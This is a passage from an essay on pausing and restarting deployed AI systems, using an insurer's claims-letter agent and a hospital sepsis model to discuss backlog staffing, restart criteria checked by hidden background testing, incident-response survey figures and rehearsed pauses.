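The difficulty in pausing an agent is usually the amount of work people must take over. The insurer's agent sends 480 letters in an eight-hour day. If the insurer has kept only two handlers who can do this work, and each completes ten claims an hour, they will finish 160 a day. The backlog will grow by 320 claims a day and reach 1,600 after a five-day pause. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the agent, even if she has full authority and strong evidence of a fault.

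She could decide in advance which claims the handlers will take first, such as those from people who can't live in their homes, and tell the other customers to expect a delay. She could also keep more staff in practice by giving them some claims each week that the agent would otherwise handle. Both cost money while the agent works normally. An insurer that cuts its staff to the number it needs on normal days saves that money, but it also makes a pause so disruptive that nobody may dare to order one.

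### Deciding when to restart

Herrmann's timed button for brake assistants turns the system back on automatically, which is sensible when a driver switches off a working assistant for a few minutes. But if a hospital pauses a faulty sepsis model and nobody has found the cause by the deadline, the model should stay off until someone decides to turn it back on.

When people order the pause, they should also write down the conditions for ending it. If they wait, pressure to restart may influence the standard they choose. For instance, a hospital might decide to restore the alerts when the daily number returns to its earlier level. Across the 24 hospitals in the sepsis study, alerts were still rising five weeks after the first COVID-19 case, so under this rule a hospital that paused its model at the same stage as Michigan would have had to keep it off for at least a week. The rule also wouldn't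 measure accuracy, because a model that misses sick patients produces few alerts.

A better test is to run the model in the background without showing staff its scores. The hospital can then compare the alerts the model would have given with the patients who developed sepsis. Since nobody acts on a hidden alert, this also avoids the problem Ansari and colleagues identified, in which successful treatment makes a correct alert look false.

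Suppose the hospital wants at least 15% of alerts to be correct. Over five days, the hidden model produces 100 alerts, and 20 of those patients develop sepsis. That is 20%, but with so few alerts the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true share could be as low as 12%. After 20 days, 80 of 400 alerts have been correct. The margin is now about four points, which makes the lowest plausible share 16%, and the hospital could be fairly confident that the model meets its standard.

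If the model is sound, some patients will go without a useful warning during those 15 extra days. A hospital might accept weaker evidence for a tool that saves many lives, or restore the alerts on one ward first. It should also check that the nurses can cope with the number of alerts. A hidden test can count the alerts, but it can't show whether nurses would keep up with them, because the nurses don't see them.

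An organisation has to know what a fault was before it can restart a system on the basis that the fault is fixed. In ISACA's poll, 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or to regulators, and 27% had little or no confidence. An organisation that can't find the cause may have to choose between leaving a useful system off indefinitely and restarting it with extra checks, such as a second reviewer for every decision during the first month.

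### Practising a pause

*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on another ISACA survey, in which 71% of organisations had never run an exercise for an AI-related security incident. Only 3% had mature, formal instructions, and 30% had not begun to work on their response. The exercises cover events such as leaked data, AI-assisted fraud and employees misusing chatbots, so an organisation could have run all of them and never practised working for a day without its fraud model.

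By rehearsing a pause, an organisation can measure how long each step takes instead of guessing. The insurer could place a harmless test error in the agent's work, see how long a handler takes to notice it, and time each step until the agent stops. Handlers would then work without the agent for an afternoon, and the technical team would restart it from the list of unfinished claims. If nobody can find that list, the insurer will learn this during a rehearsal rather than after customers have received wrong letters.

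The exercise should sometimes happen at night or during a holiday. If only one person may stop the agent, and she answers her phone 70% of the time outside office hours, a handler who finds a fault during those hours will get no reply 30% of the time. With three authorised people who are each as easy to reach, and whose absences are unrelated, the chance that nobody answers falls to 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or about 3%. The chance is much higher if all three tend to be unavailable at the same time, such as at Christmas.
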